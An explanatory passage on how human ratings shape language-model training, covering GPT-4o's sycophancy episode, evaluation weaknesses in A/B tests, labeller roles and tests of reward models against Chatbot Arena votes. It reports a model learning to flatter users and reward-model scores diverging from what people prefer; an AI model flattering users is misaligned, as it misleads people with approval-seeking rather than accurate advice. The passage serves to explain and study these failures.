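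Users are also more likely than labellers to reward flattery, because they rate answers to their own questions, often about their own plans and beliefs, and nobody instructs them to check whether an answer is true. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, so it still meant to learn from users' approval but to measure it differently.

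*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before release, but OpenAI launched it because users had liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. The testers had received instructions about tone and style but none about sycophancy. The tests had the same weakness as those of the 2019 summariser, because the approval that had helped train the model was also used as evidence that the training had worked. For the summariser, that approval came from labellers rather than users.

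ChatGPT's ratings evidently influenced the model, whereas a translation model learned almost nothing from eBay's star ratings. But ChatGPT's ratings measured momentary approval rather than the quality of the advice, and collecting more of them would not have changed that.

### What people still judge

Human comparisons now make up a smaller part of training, but developers still collect them. NVIDIA's 2026 Nemotron 3.5 models, for example, learned partly from newly collected preference data. Human labellers increasingly do the work that cheaper methods cannot. Qualified labellers judged specialist answers for HelpSteer3-Preference, and people verified the examples that guided AI labelling in Skywork-Reward-V2.

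Researchers also check automatic judges against human judgments, as Lee and colleagues did for their AI labels and Rafailov and colleagues did for their GPT-4 prompts. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena to test reward models. They also trained language models against a selection of reward models and had the site's users vote on the results. Among the strongest reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard automatic test, tended to produce language models that people liked less.
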